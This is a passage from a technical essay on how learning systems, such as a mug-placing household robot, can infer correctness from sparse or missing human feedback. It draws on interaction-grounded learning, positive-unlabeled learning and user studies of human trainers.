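
### Learning from the whole reaction

The camera could also record a smile, a sigh or a gesture. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced an approach in which the learner tries to infer a hidden reward from such reactions without being told what they mean. It learns a policy together with a decoder that turns each reaction into a number between 0 and 1.

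Simply maximizing the decoded reward would fail, because a decoder that always outputs 1 would be perfect. Xie and colleagues instead maximize the difference between the policy's average decoded reward and that of random actions. This difference equals

(accuracy of the policy − accuracy of random actions) × D,

where D is the decoder's average output after correct actions minus its average output after wrong ones.

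The method needs three assumptions. The reaction must carry information about the reward, and it must not depend on the context or the action once the reward is fixed. Random actions must also usually be wrong, because otherwise the learner could mistake wrong actions for correct ones. With four places and one correct answer, the best policy and a perfect decoder score (1 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.75. The worst policy and a decoder that swaps smiles and frowns score (0 − 0.25) × (−1) = 0.25, so the learner picks the right pair. With only two places, both pairs score 0.5 and the learner can't tell them apart.

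In this framework, an ordinary "good" button is a very limited reaction. If the decoder outputs 1 for a press and 0 for silence, D is the crediting rate q, and the second assumption requires q to be the same for every action and context. Richer reactions can raise D, which lowers the regret bound because it grows as T^(2/3)/D. They still require an assumption about how the owner reacts.

Later work relaxes that assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the action as well as the reward. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the context, so that different users can express satisfaction differently. The second paper also gives the hidden reward three values (satisfied, dissatisfied, and indifferent or inattentive) because a binary reward can't separate indifference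 from dissatisfaction.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning from users' reactions is possible even when each user shows pleasure differently. The learner first acts at random and trains a model to predict, from the context and the reaction, which action it took. If only one of four places is correct, a pleased reaction shows for certain that the learner chose that place, while a displeased one leaves the other three equally likely. The learner can therefore recognize a pleased reaction by how sharply it narrows down the action.

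The proof requires the success rates of all actions in a context to add up to less than half the number of actions. The household robot just misses this condition, since its rates of 0.8 for the cupboard, 0.6 for the desk and 0.1 for the dishwasher add up to 1.5, exactly half of three. Adding a fourth place that is never right would meet it. The proof also requires the context and reaction together to reveal the reward with certainty, which an ambiguous zero alone doesn't do.

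In one experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. It received a picture of the next digit after a correct answer and of the previous digit after a wrong one, without being told what the pictures meant. After 60,000 rounds, it recognized about 90% of new digits.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation in which a chatbot asks a clarifying question before making a booking. The user reacts only at the end. The learner first identifies which final situations it can reach reliably, then learns to decode reactions in each, and finally learns to reach the good ones. The extra exploration raises the regret bound from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

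Some final situations are equally good or bad whatever the learner does next, as when a chatbot can only say "I don't know". Reactions there look the same for every action, so the designer has to supply the reward. In a synthetic task, the learner reached an average reward of about 0.70, compared with 0.729 for the best policy. The user in that task reacted every time, and the reaction always revealed the reward to a learner that could decode it, so the result is weak evidence about users who sometimes don't react. On restaurant and movie bookings, the learner reached 0.95 out of 1.

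## Does withholding depend on the action?

If the owner has only a "good" button and the robot can't ask questions, whether the robot can learn the best action depends on what the crediting rate, q, varies with. When q is the same everywhere, the best action still has the highest average reward. When q varies with the context but not with the action, the robot can still find the best action in each context, although some models will get it wrong. When q varies with the action, the robot can settle on a worse place and keep choosing it however long it trains.

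### When the crediting rate depends only on the context

A robot that keeps a separate average for each action in each context always compares actions at the same crediting rate. But most contextual bandits have too many contexts for this, so they use a model that shares parameters across contexts, such as LinUCB's weighted sum of features. Such a model can fit the correctness rates and still fail to fit the rewards.

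Suppose the only feature is the time of day, with morning, afternoon and evening coded as 0, 1 and 2. The cupboard is correct for 60% of mugs at all three times. The dishwasher is correct more often as the day goes on because more of the mugs are dirty. The owner rushes out in the morning but has time to press the button in the evening.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
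| Cupboard: correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dishwasher: correct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cupboard: average reward | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Dishwasher: average reward | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Dishwasher: best straight-line fit to rewards | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The average rewards rank the two places correctly at every time of day. A straight line also fits the correctness rates of both places exactly, so a linear model would do well with clean rewards. But the dishwasher's average rewards lie on a curve, and the best straight line through them is too high in the afternoon. The model predicts 0.36 for the dishwasher and 0.30 for the cupboard, so every afternoon the robot picks the dishwasher, which is correct 50% of the time, over the cupboard, which is correct 60% of the time. Separate averages for each time of day, or a model that can fit a curve, would solve the problem.

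Positive-unlabeled learning usually needs a stronger assumption, that all positive examples are equally likely to be labeled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* explains that a constant labeling rate preserves the ranking of all examples, so a classifier can treat unlabeled examples as negative and still rank the most likely positives first. If the rate varies between examples, the ranking can be wrong. A bandit only has to rank the actions available in one context, so the rate can vary between contexts, with mugs getting more praise than books, for example.

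### How the robot can settle on the worse place

Suppose the owner works at the desk and notices the mugs there, but seldom opens the cupboard. The cupboard is the correct place 80% of the time, and the owner credits 40% of the correct placements there. The desk is the correct place 60% of the time, and the owner credits 70% of the correct placements there.

| | Correct (p) | Credited (q) | Average reward (pq) |
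|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Desk | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The robot learns to choose the desk. Its regret in presses is as low as it should be, because the desk earns the most presses, but it loses 0.2 correct placements per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. More data reinforces the mistake, because the desk's lead in presses becomes clearer. After about 185 tries of each place, that lead is twice the typical error.

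In general, a better action a loses to a worse action b when

q(x,a) / q(x,b) < p(x,b) / p(x,a).

Here the left side is 0.57 and the right side is 0.75. The closer two actions are in accuracy, the smaller the difference in crediting needed to reverse their order. If one place is correct 98% of the time and another 96%, the order reverses if the owner credits the better one about 2% less often when it is correct. Once a learner has eliminated its bad actions, the order of the remaining ones depends heavily on how often the owner credits each when it is correct.

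Fortunately, a small difference in crediting can only do limited damage. If all the crediting rates in a context lie between q_min and q_max, the action with the highest average reward has an accuracy of at least

(q_min / q_max) × the best accuracy.

This follows because the chosen action's pq is at least as large as the most accurate action's. If crediting rates are between 0.45 and 0.5 and the best accuracy is 0.8, the robot chooses an action that is correct at least 72% of the time.

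Variation in q can also help, because the differences in average reward grow if people credit the better actions more readily. Swapping the two crediting rates in the example would give the cupboard an average reward of 0.56 and the desk 0.24. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* describes an assumption of this kind, the "probabilistic gap", under which the labeling rate rises with the probability that an example is positive, which preserves the ranking. In the survey's examples, doctors are less likely to diagnose diseases with few symptoms, and people click more often on ads that interest them more.

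Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, simulated early and late diagnosis of high-risk patients in medical records, where a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy or hasn't been diagnosed yet. All the methods they tested improved when high-risk patients tended to be diagnosed early, and most got worse when those patients tended to be diagnosed late.

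### Two worlds that look the same

Even a cleverer algorithm can't detect that the owner overlooks the cupboard. We can prove this with one more set of numbers, in which the values for the desk stay the same and those for the cupboard change.

| | Cupboard | Desk | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | p = 0.8, q = 0.4 | p = 0.6, q = 0.7 | Cupboard |
| World 2 | p = 0.4, q = 0.8 | p = 0.6, q = 0.7 | Desk |

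In both worlds, the cupboard earns a press 32% of the time and the desk 42% of the time. Whatever rule the robot follows, it sees the same rewards with the same probabilities, so over T rounds it chooses the cupboard the same number of times on average. Call that number N. In World 1, each of the T − N desk choices loses 0.2 correct placements. In World 2, each of the N cupboard choices loses 0.2. The two regrets are

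0.2(T − N) and 0.2N,

which add up to 0.2T. At least one of them is therefore 0.1T or more, and the robot has linear regret in that world.

Flipping a coin every round gives a regret of exactly 0.1T in both worlds, so no algorithm can guarantee lower regret than guessing. A robot that follows the presses does very well in World 2 but has a regret of almost 0.2T in World 1. A designer who has reason to think one world more likely can build that belief into the robot, but no number of presses will change it.

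### Noise that varies from round to round

Resler and Mansour also studied noise whose chance of flipping an outcome is drawn anew for each action in each round, uniformly between 0 and one half. The table compares regret under this noise with regret under constant noise, for T rounds and K actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. As before, ε is 1 minus twice the flip probability.

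| Noise | Regret if the learner sees the noise level | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | √(TK)/ε | √(TK)/ε |
| Varying | T^(2/3)K^(1/3) | T |

A learner that sees each round's noise level before it acts can ignore feedback that is close to a coin flip and correct the rest for noise. Its regret still grows faster than √T in the worst case, because the actions may differ only in the noisiest rounds.

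Resler and Mansour's proof for a learner that can't see the noise levels uses two actions. The better action fails in a quarter of rounds, whatever the noise. The worse action succeeds when the chance of a flip is below a quarter and fails otherwise, so it fails in half of all rounds. Because it fails only in the noisier rounds, its failures are flipped more often than its successes. Both actions therefore appear to fail in 3/8 of rounds, and the learner's regret over T rounds is at least T/8.

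The average chance of a flip is one quarter for both actions. Variation alone would not stop a learner that averages over many rounds from ranking the actions correctly. The ranking can go wrong because the proof lets an adversary choose the outcomes after seeing the noise, which links the two. The noise also turns failures into successes, so the result doesn't apply directly to withheld rewards, but the same kind of link can mislead the robot.

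Suppose the owner works at home on half of all days. The cupboard is correct for 60% of mugs every day. The desk is correct for 80% on home days and 20% on other days, or 50% overall. The owner credits 80% of correct placements on home days and 20% on other days, wherever the mug is. A robot that doesn't know which days are home days gets presses for 30% of cupboard placements and 34% of desk placements, so it prefers the desk. Correct desk placements fall mostly on home days, so the owner credits 68% of them overall, compared with 50% of correct cupboard placements.

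Once the robot's context includes whether the owner is at home, the crediting rate no longer depends on the action. The robot then learns to use the desk on home days and the cupboard on other days, and is correct 70% of the time. So before concluding that the owner treats the two places differently, a designer should check whether the context leaves out something that affects both correctness and attention.

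### Estimating the crediting rate from known answers

The robot needs information that separates p from q. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, get it from examples that are certainly positive. They assume that every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label. They first train a classifier to predict whether an example has a label. For an example with features x, the probability that it is positive is then

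P(positive | x) = P(label | x) / c.

To estimate c, they average the classifier's predictions over labeled examples held out of training. If those examples have features that only positives have, each has a probability of exactly c of being labeled. In principle one example would be enough, but averaging reduces the effect of errors in the classifier's predictions. In one test with artificial data, they labeled 20% of the positives and estimated c as 0.1928 from 20 labeled examples.

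With c, a learner can also work out how much of each zero to count as a success. Elkan and Noto treat each unlabeled example as partly positive and partly negative. Here, the weight on the positive part is the chance that a zero followed a correct action, p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

However, their way of estimating c doesn't work for the robot. A press proves that a particular placement was correct, but other mugs that look the same may belong elsewhere. If cupboard placements get a press 40% of the time, the classifier predicts 0.4 for all of them, including the ones with a press, so the average is 0.4. The robot would then conclude that q is 0.4 and the cupboard is always correct.

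A weaker condition is enough. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* describes an "anchor set", a group of examples that are all positive. The fraction of the set that is labeled estimates c, even if positives and negatives are hard to tell apart elsewhere. The robot's designer could create such a set by including items with known answers. For example, the owner could write down where 100 mugs belong, and the robot could put them there over the next few weeks. If the owner presses the button for 50 of them, q is about 0.5, and a place that earns presses 40% of the time is correct about 80% of the time.

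The typical error in the estimate of q, as a fraction of q, is √((1 − q)/(qn)) for n planted items. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 items if q is 0.5, 900 if it is 0.1, and about 100,000 if it is 0.001. Planting is therefore practical for an owner who presses often, but difficult for a product whose users almost never give feedback. The planted items should look ordinary, because an owner who recognizes a test may press more than usual.

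### When the rate differs between items

A single value of q is misleading if the owner rewards correct placements more often in some places than in others. Suppose the designer plants mugs only on the desk and finds q = 0.7. Dividing the cupboard's press rate of 0.32 by 0.7 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.46, below the desk's 0.42/0.7 = 0.6, so the robot still prefers the desk. Planting mugs in the cupboard too gives q = 0.4 there, which raises its estimated accuracy to 0.32/0.4 = 0.8 and puts it first. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* points out that the division also works in reverse. If the designer knows how often each kind of placement is correct, dividing its press rate by that accuracy gives q for each kind.

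Without such knowledge, we can't tell from a flexible model's fit which rate is which. Weng and Engelhard point out that swapping the two functions leaves the fit unchanged. The cupboard in the two worlds is an example, since 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.8 are both 0.32.

Assuming a particular shape for the two functions helps, but they can still be swapped. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) assume that both rates follow logistic curves, which are S-shaped functions of a weighted sum of the features. They prove that the data then determine the two curves but not which is which. To decide, they assume that the curve for being positive has the larger weights in total. For the robot, this would mean assuming that the features predict where things belong more strongly than they predict the owner's habits, and the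 robot couldn't confirm that from the presses.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, suggest assuming that the labeling rate depends on fewer features than the class does, which may be easier to justify. The chance that the owner credits a correct placement might depend only on whether the place is in plain view, while correctness also depends on the item. The designer can then split the data into placements in plain view and placements out of sight, and treat q as constant within each group. Each group still needs its own source of certainty, such as an item that everyone knows belongs in the cupboard.

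With a separate rate q for each group, each press represents 1/q correct placements. For the cupboard, where q = 0.4, that is 1/0.4 = 2.5 placements, of which 1.5 went unrewarded. To train a classifier, Bekker and colleagues give the rewarded example a weight of 2.5 and add a copy labeled negative with a weight of −1.5, which cancels the correct placements that were wrongly counted as errors.

This method is sensitive to estimated rates that are too low. If the designer estimates the cupboard's rate as 0.2, its 32 presses stand for 160 correct placements in 100 rounds, which is impossible. An estimate of 0.8 gives 40, which is wrong by less. *PUe* (2026), which uses neural networks to estimate the labeling rates, also warns of large errors when a mistaken estimate is close to zero. It adds a penalty to avoid a useless solution in which labeled examples have a rate near 1 and unlabeled ones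 have a rate near 0.

In Weng and Engelhard's simulations, performance depended heavily on which features a method could use. Each of the 4,000 simulated patients had four features, two of which affected the outcome and two the time of diagnosis. A method that predicted the labeling rate from only the two features affecting the time of diagnosis did almost as well as a classifier trained on the true outcomes. The same method failed completely when it could use all four features to predict both the outcome and the labeling rate. Methods that assumed a constant labeling rate also did much worse than the restricted method, but they caught up when the time of diagnosis no longer depended on the features.

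Timing can replace some of this knowledge. A model that also uses the dates of diagnoses can estimate how many were still to come when the records ended, if the records run long enough for new diagnoses to level off. Weng and Engelhard recommend this only when the labeling rate varies and nobody can identify the features behind it. For the robot, which waits one minute for a press, the times of the presses could show whether many more would have come after the cut-off, but they would reveal nothing about an owner who never meant to press.

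### What a practitioner can measure

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* presents a statistical test for whether the labeling rate is constant. The test approximates the full set of positives by adding the unlabeled examples most similar to the labeled ones until it reaches the known share of positives. It then checks whether the real labels differ from a random sample of that set by more than chance would explain. The recommended version kept false alarms below 5% on all seven real data sets. Under one labeling scheme, it detected the milder of two deviations between 24% and 100% of the time, depending on the data. Overestimating the share of positives often caused false alarms.

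The test is useful because methods that allow the rate to vary are slower and often less accurate when the rate is constant. On one set of images, such a method classified 72% of examples correctly, compared with 81% for a method that assumed a constant rate.

But it can't show whether withholding depends on the action in the robot's case. Suppose the designer knows that, over equal numbers of cupboard and desk placements, 70% are correct, as in World 1. The presses also fit a third world in which the owner credits 53% of all correct placements, and cupboard placements are correct 61% of the time and desk placements 79%. Any test that rarely raises a false alarm in this third world will also rarely detect the varying rate in World 1, because the data look the same in both.

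Planted items give more direct evidence, if some belong in each place. With 20 known correct placements in the cupboard and 20 on the desk, the World 1 owner would press the button for about 8 and 14, a difference of twice the typical error. Showing that two rates are nearly equal takes many more items, but the designer only needs to estimate them closely enough to limit the possible loss. If the lowest rate is at least 90% of the highest, the robot's choice is at least 90% as accurate as the best one.

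Asking about zeros also works if the designer keeps the answers for each place separate. About 7 in 10 cupboard zeros follow a correct placement in World 1, compared with about 1 in 10 in World 2, so ten questions would usually be enough to tell the worlds apart. Pooling the cupboard and desk answers would give only an average crediting rate, which could hide the difference between the cupboard and the desk.

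A designer who has no known answers can instead change how often the owner checks. Suppose the robot reminds the owner to check every placement for a week, and the crediting rate rises to 0.9 for both places. In World 1, the cupboard's average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.72 and the desk's from 0.42 to 0.54, so the cupboard now has the higher average. If accuracy stayed the same, only a change in the relative crediting rates can explain this reversal. An unchanged order would be weaker evidence, because the reminders might raise both rates by the same proportion and leave the owner's preference for the desk in place.

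## What human teachers mean by giving no reward

To interpret silence, a learner needs estimates of how often people stay silent after correct actions and after wrong ones. A designer can measure these rates for one owner with planted items or follow-up questions. Several research teams have measured them for groups by watching people train a cartoon dog, a game character or a chat program.

### How often trainers stayed silent

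Loftin and colleagues used a contextual bandit task in their user studies. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of a field, and every two seconds a rat ran in from one of 12 points, three on each side. The dog ran toward one of the four sides, and if it chose the correct side, it chased the rat away. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Trainers pressed a button when they considered the training complete.

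The researchers then sorted the sessions by how often the trainer responded to correct and wrong actions. Balanced trainers responded to more than half of each. Reward-focused trainers responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones, and punishment-focused trainers did the reverse. Inactive trainers responded to fewer than half of each.

About 100 volunteers came from a game design class, a university mailing list and two online communities for dog training. In later studies, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned a bonus if the learner got at least 90% of the situations right. The table combines three of these later studies.

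| Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Paid online workers | 446 (86%) | 59 (11%) | 4 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

In the 125 reward-focused sessions, silence was more likely after a wrong action than after a correct one, so the learner should have treated it as evidence of an error. Silence was evidence of a correct action in the six punishment-focused sessions. Very few people train like the punishment-focused owner in the earlier examples.

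Trainers classed as "balanced" can mean different things by silence. A trainer who responds to 95% of correct actions and 60% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but is eight times as likely to stay silent after an error as after a correct action. If the two percentages are swapped, the trainer still counts as balanced, but silence is eight times as likely after a correct action. Loftin and colleagues point out that a learner that interprets silence could therefore help some balanced trainers too.

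These habits also depend on having two buttons. If the trainers had only been able to reward the dog, they would have responded to errors with silence, and silence would then have been evidence against an action in almost every session, including the balanced ones.

The difference between the two groups probably comes partly from whom the researchers recruited. Many dog trainers reward good behavior and avoid punishment, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. In the second, all but four participants had such experience, and three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. The online workers had no special connection to dogs, and the bonus gave them a reason to give as much feedback as they could. The researchers also left out online sessions in which the learner got fewer than half of the situations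 right, which may have removed some of the trainers who gave less feedback.

The learner's appearance mattered less than the researchers expected. They thought people might hesitate to punish a dog, so they also showed the learner as a robot, a snake or an arrow. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow. In a later comparison, 24% of sessions were reward-focused when the dog cried out after a punishment and 10% when it didn't, but that difference could be due to chance.

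About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, compared with 3.4% in the first study of online workers. One volunteer described hitting the wrong buttons, and another had trouble with the timing. The 5% error rate assumed in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for people who are concentrating on the task.

### Trainers who changed their habits

Loftin and colleagues compared the trainer's strategy in the first and second halves of each volunteer session. The strategy changed category in 15% of sessions in the first study and 8% in the second. The most common change in the first study was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused. The researchers suggest that these trainers wanted to protect a behavior the dog had already learned, so they started punishing the remaining errors.

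This comparison can miss changes that matter to a learner. One participant ignored errors throughout but rewarded every correct response at first, then switched to "random reward for correct responses" as the dog improved. Suppose this trainer went from rewarding all correct actions to rewarding 60% of them, while the dog's accuracy rose to 95%. Every silence would follow an error at first, but by the end 88% of silences would follow correct actions. The trainer would still count as reward-focused in both halves, because they rewarded most correct actions and ignored the wrong ones.

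Another participant rewarded generously at first and began punishing mistakes once the dog had "learned" the correct action. Silence from this trainer could suggest an error early in the session, but later it could suggest that the trainer saw nothing to correct. I-SABL, which learns a trainer's habits from the whole session, would average over the two periods.

### Did decoding silence help with real people?

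In the first volunteer study, SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, far more often than the learners that averaged rewards. But the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, so, like those learners, it ignored silence.

The second study measured the value of decoding by comparing the same version of SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL. The two learners took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the situations right. I-SABL was significantly faster only at reaching a fully correct policy and at satisfying the trainer, which is consistent with its need to learn the trainer's habits first.

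SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who gave explicit feedback less often, so SABL had more rounds to ignore. This is plausible, but the studies had different participants, so other differences between them could have contributed.

The second study was also a favorable test for I-SABL. Only 26 people completed a session, and most of them were reward-focused, which made their silence informative. Online workers who responded to almost everything would have given I-SABL far fewer silences to interpret. The researchers again left out the averaging learners, so the study compares interpreting silence with ignoring it, but not with counting it as zero.

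### Telling teachers how the learner will treat silence

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea of deciding beforehand what a teacher's silence means. In the study, 26 people watched recorded games of Pac-Man that paused after each move, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They stayed silent about 30% of the time.

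After a practice session, the researchers split the participants into two groups of 13. Everyone first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two videos, which looked new but showed the same moves.

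The researchers gave each set of judgements to a policy-shaping learner, which combined them with what it learned from the game's own score. The learner played 1,000 games on each board. It gained 500 points for winning a game and lost 500 for dying, with smaller amounts for food and time. The table shows the average score over the 1,000 games, so a higher number means that the judgements helped the learner improve sooner.

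| Source of the judgements | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Compared with letting people respond as they liked, telling them that silence would count as approval made their judgements less useful on both boards. This was possibly because the instructions told them to press the "correct" key only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, which would have produced fewer positive responses. Telling people that silence would count as disapproval made almost no difference.

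The simulated teacher did worse than people because it was based on only one way of winning and marked other good moves as bad. SABL has a similar weakness, since it assumes each situation has exactly one correct action.

Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner treated silence. When it learned from judgements people gave before hearing any instructions about silence, counting silence as "good" improved its performance on both boards. Even when people had been told that silence meant "bad", counting it as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad".

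This seems to contradict the dog study, in which volunteers' silence usually meant an error. But most of the difference could come from how many of the recorded moves were good. Suppose 80% of the moves were good, and people stayed silent after 25% of the good moves and 50% of the bad ones. They would be silent 30% of the time, as in the study.

| In 100 moves | Response | Silence |
|---|---|---|
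| Good moves | 60 | 20 |
| Bad moves | 10 | 10 |

Here silence lowers the chance that the move was good from 80% to 67%, so it is evidence of a bad move. But policy shaping starts by giving every move a 50% chance of being good. With the researchers' setting for how reliable people are, one positive judgement raises this to 70% and one negative judgement lowers it to 30%. Counting silence as "good" therefore brings the learner's estimate close to the true 67%, while ignoring silence leaves it at 50%.

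Cederborg and colleagues give a similar warning. Their learner did significantly better when they replaced all the judgements with "good" than when they replaced them all with "bad", so the recorded moves were better than random. This result shows that a learner needs a realistic starting estimate of its own accuracy before it interprets anyone's silence, but not that people meant their silence as approval.

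### Rewards as comments on an action

What people mean by giving no reward depends partly on whether they expect rewards to work as incentives or as messages. If a reward is an incentive, the teacher has to keep giving it to maintain the behavior. But a teacher who uses a reward to tell the learner that an action is correct has less reason to repeat it once they think the learner has understood.

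Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a task that separates these two ideas. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into a garden. Rewarding every correct step clearly shows which steps are right, but it also lets a reward-maximizing dog walk the path, cut back through the garden and collect the same rewards again. Similarly, an owner who praises a robot for each mug it puts in the cupboard could teach it to take the mugs out and put them back.

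In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs each take one step, and responded to each dog on a scale from a mild shock, through doing nothing, to a few treats. The responses of 36 people would have rewarded a dog for going in circles, even by each person's own judgement of what dogs prefer. With the strongest reward scored as 1 and the strongest punishment as −1, one six-step loop through the garden earned an average total of 1.20.

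People might treat "good dog" as a message but a biscuit as an incentive. To check this, the researchers gave 40 people a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, and another 40 a scale with only praise and scolding. In the first group, 36 people rewarded at least one loop, as did 35 in the second. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found something similar for punishment: people expected a costless punishment that communicated disapproval to work as well as one that imposed a cost.

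These findings support learners such as SABL, which treat feedback as evidence about the correct action. But such findings have to come from tasks with several steps. Ho and colleagues note that when a learner only chooses one of several actions, as in a contextual bandit, both ideas predict the same feedback. Applying their findings to bandits means assuming that people use rewards the same way in simpler tasks.

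In the same experiment, some participants had a habit that could mislead SABL. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so misunderstanding the goal doesn't explain the habit. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first. An owner with this habit would praise a robot for putting a mug anywhere off the floor, and the robot could not use that praise to choose between the desk and the cupboard.

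### Praise that fades as the learner improves

In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got, and it performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh days. Rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 per day but still averaged about 0.65 on the last day. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on this experiment, suggests that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

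A longer version with 41 people included seven perfect days in a row. Rewards fell a little faster, by about 0.05 per day, and were still about 0.43 after the last perfect day. People also judged the dog's ability accurately, so they probably knew it no longer needed much teaching.

In these experiments, people had to respond to each step before they could see the next one, so the results show how praise weakens rather than how often people stop giving it. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a chat agent of the same name that started conversations, made jokes and introduced people to each other in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Users could reward or punish it whenever they liked, but did not have to. Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 gave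 feedback 20 times or fewer.

Cobot clearly learned what some users liked, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that an agent had failed to learn. The most active trainer, User M, gave feedback 594 times and preferred "roll calls", a word game in which people announce that they agree with a statement. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for this user 99% of the time. Another dedicated trainer, User S, preferred comments on the social scene, and Cobot learned to choose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. Both users gave feedback less often as the experiment went on.

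Isbell and colleagues suggest that users may have grown bored with actions they once enjoyed, or may have been satisfied and seen no need to keep saying so. Users gave less feedback overall, counting both rewards and punishments, as one would expect if they were satisfied. But boredom could also make people stop responding, and we can't tell from the log why someone was silent. The researchers conclude that average reward is a poor measure of success with human users.

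The same problem applies to regret measured in presses. If an owner presses the button less often as the robot improves, a chart of presses per week could show a decline while the share of mugs in the right place rises. The designer would have to check some placements directly to tell whether the robot was improving.

### The same action can earn praise and then punishment

People may respond less to a familiar correct action because they are judging improvement. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested whether the learner's earlier behavior changes how people judge an identical action. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain cells. Depending on the group, the dog spent the first two rounds cutting through the forbidden cells, taking a safe but slow detour, or taking the fastest safe route. In the third round,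 the dog took the detour in every group.

The table shows how people judged the first step of that third round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed forbidden cells | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| Took the slow detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the fastest safe route | −10.8 | −18.0 |

The step was the same in all three groups, but people tended to reward it when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. This conflicts with SABL's assumption that the chance of each response depends only on whether the action is correct. The supervisors Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded in 2026 also responded more to recent progress than to single actions.

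The paper models this kind of feedback with the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behavior. In a contextual bandit, the advantage in terms of correctness is

A(x,a) = p(x,a) − Σ_b π(b|x) p(x,b).

Suppose the cupboard is correct for 80% of mugs, the desk for 60% and the floor for none. The robot makes its usual choice 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

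| Robot's usual choice | Robot's accuracy | Advantage of the cupboard | Advantage of the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.07 | +0.73 | +0.53 |
| Desk | 0.58 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Cupboard | 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

An owner who comments only on clear changes would praise the desk at first, then say nothing about it, and finally object to it. They would also stop praising the cupboard once the robot used it regularly. Silence from this owner means that the robot did about as well as usual. That could be good, if the robot usually chooses the cupboard, but it could also mean that the robot keeps choosing the desk.

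### What fading does to different learners

Fading praise harms a learner that averages rewards, even after it has found the best action. Suppose the robot has tried the cupboard and the desk 100 times each and earned 40 button presses at the cupboard and 30 at the desk. It now always picks the place with the higher average, and its owner, satisfied, stops pressing the button. After 34 more rounds, the cupboard's average drops below 0.30 and the robot tries the desk.

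From then on, each silence lowers the average of the place the robot has just used, so it keeps switching between the two. Their averages stay roughly equal, which means that

40 / (rounds at the cupboard) ≈ 30 / (rounds at the desk).

Before the owner fell silent, the robot was putting every mug in the cupboard. In the long run, it therefore puts three of every seven mugs (43%) on the desk, and its regret, measured in correct placements, grows linearly. If the owner notices and starts praising cupboard placements again, the robot will recover, but the problem will return when the owner is satisfied and falls silent again.

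Ignoring silence prevents this, but praise that becomes weaker can still mislead the learner. The policy-dependent feedback paper shows this happening with TAMER, which skips silent rounds and learns to predict the size of the feedback. The researchers trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and received a single reward. This was less than TAMER had predicted, so the reward acted as a punishment, lowering TAMER's estimate for staying still, and the robot moved forward.

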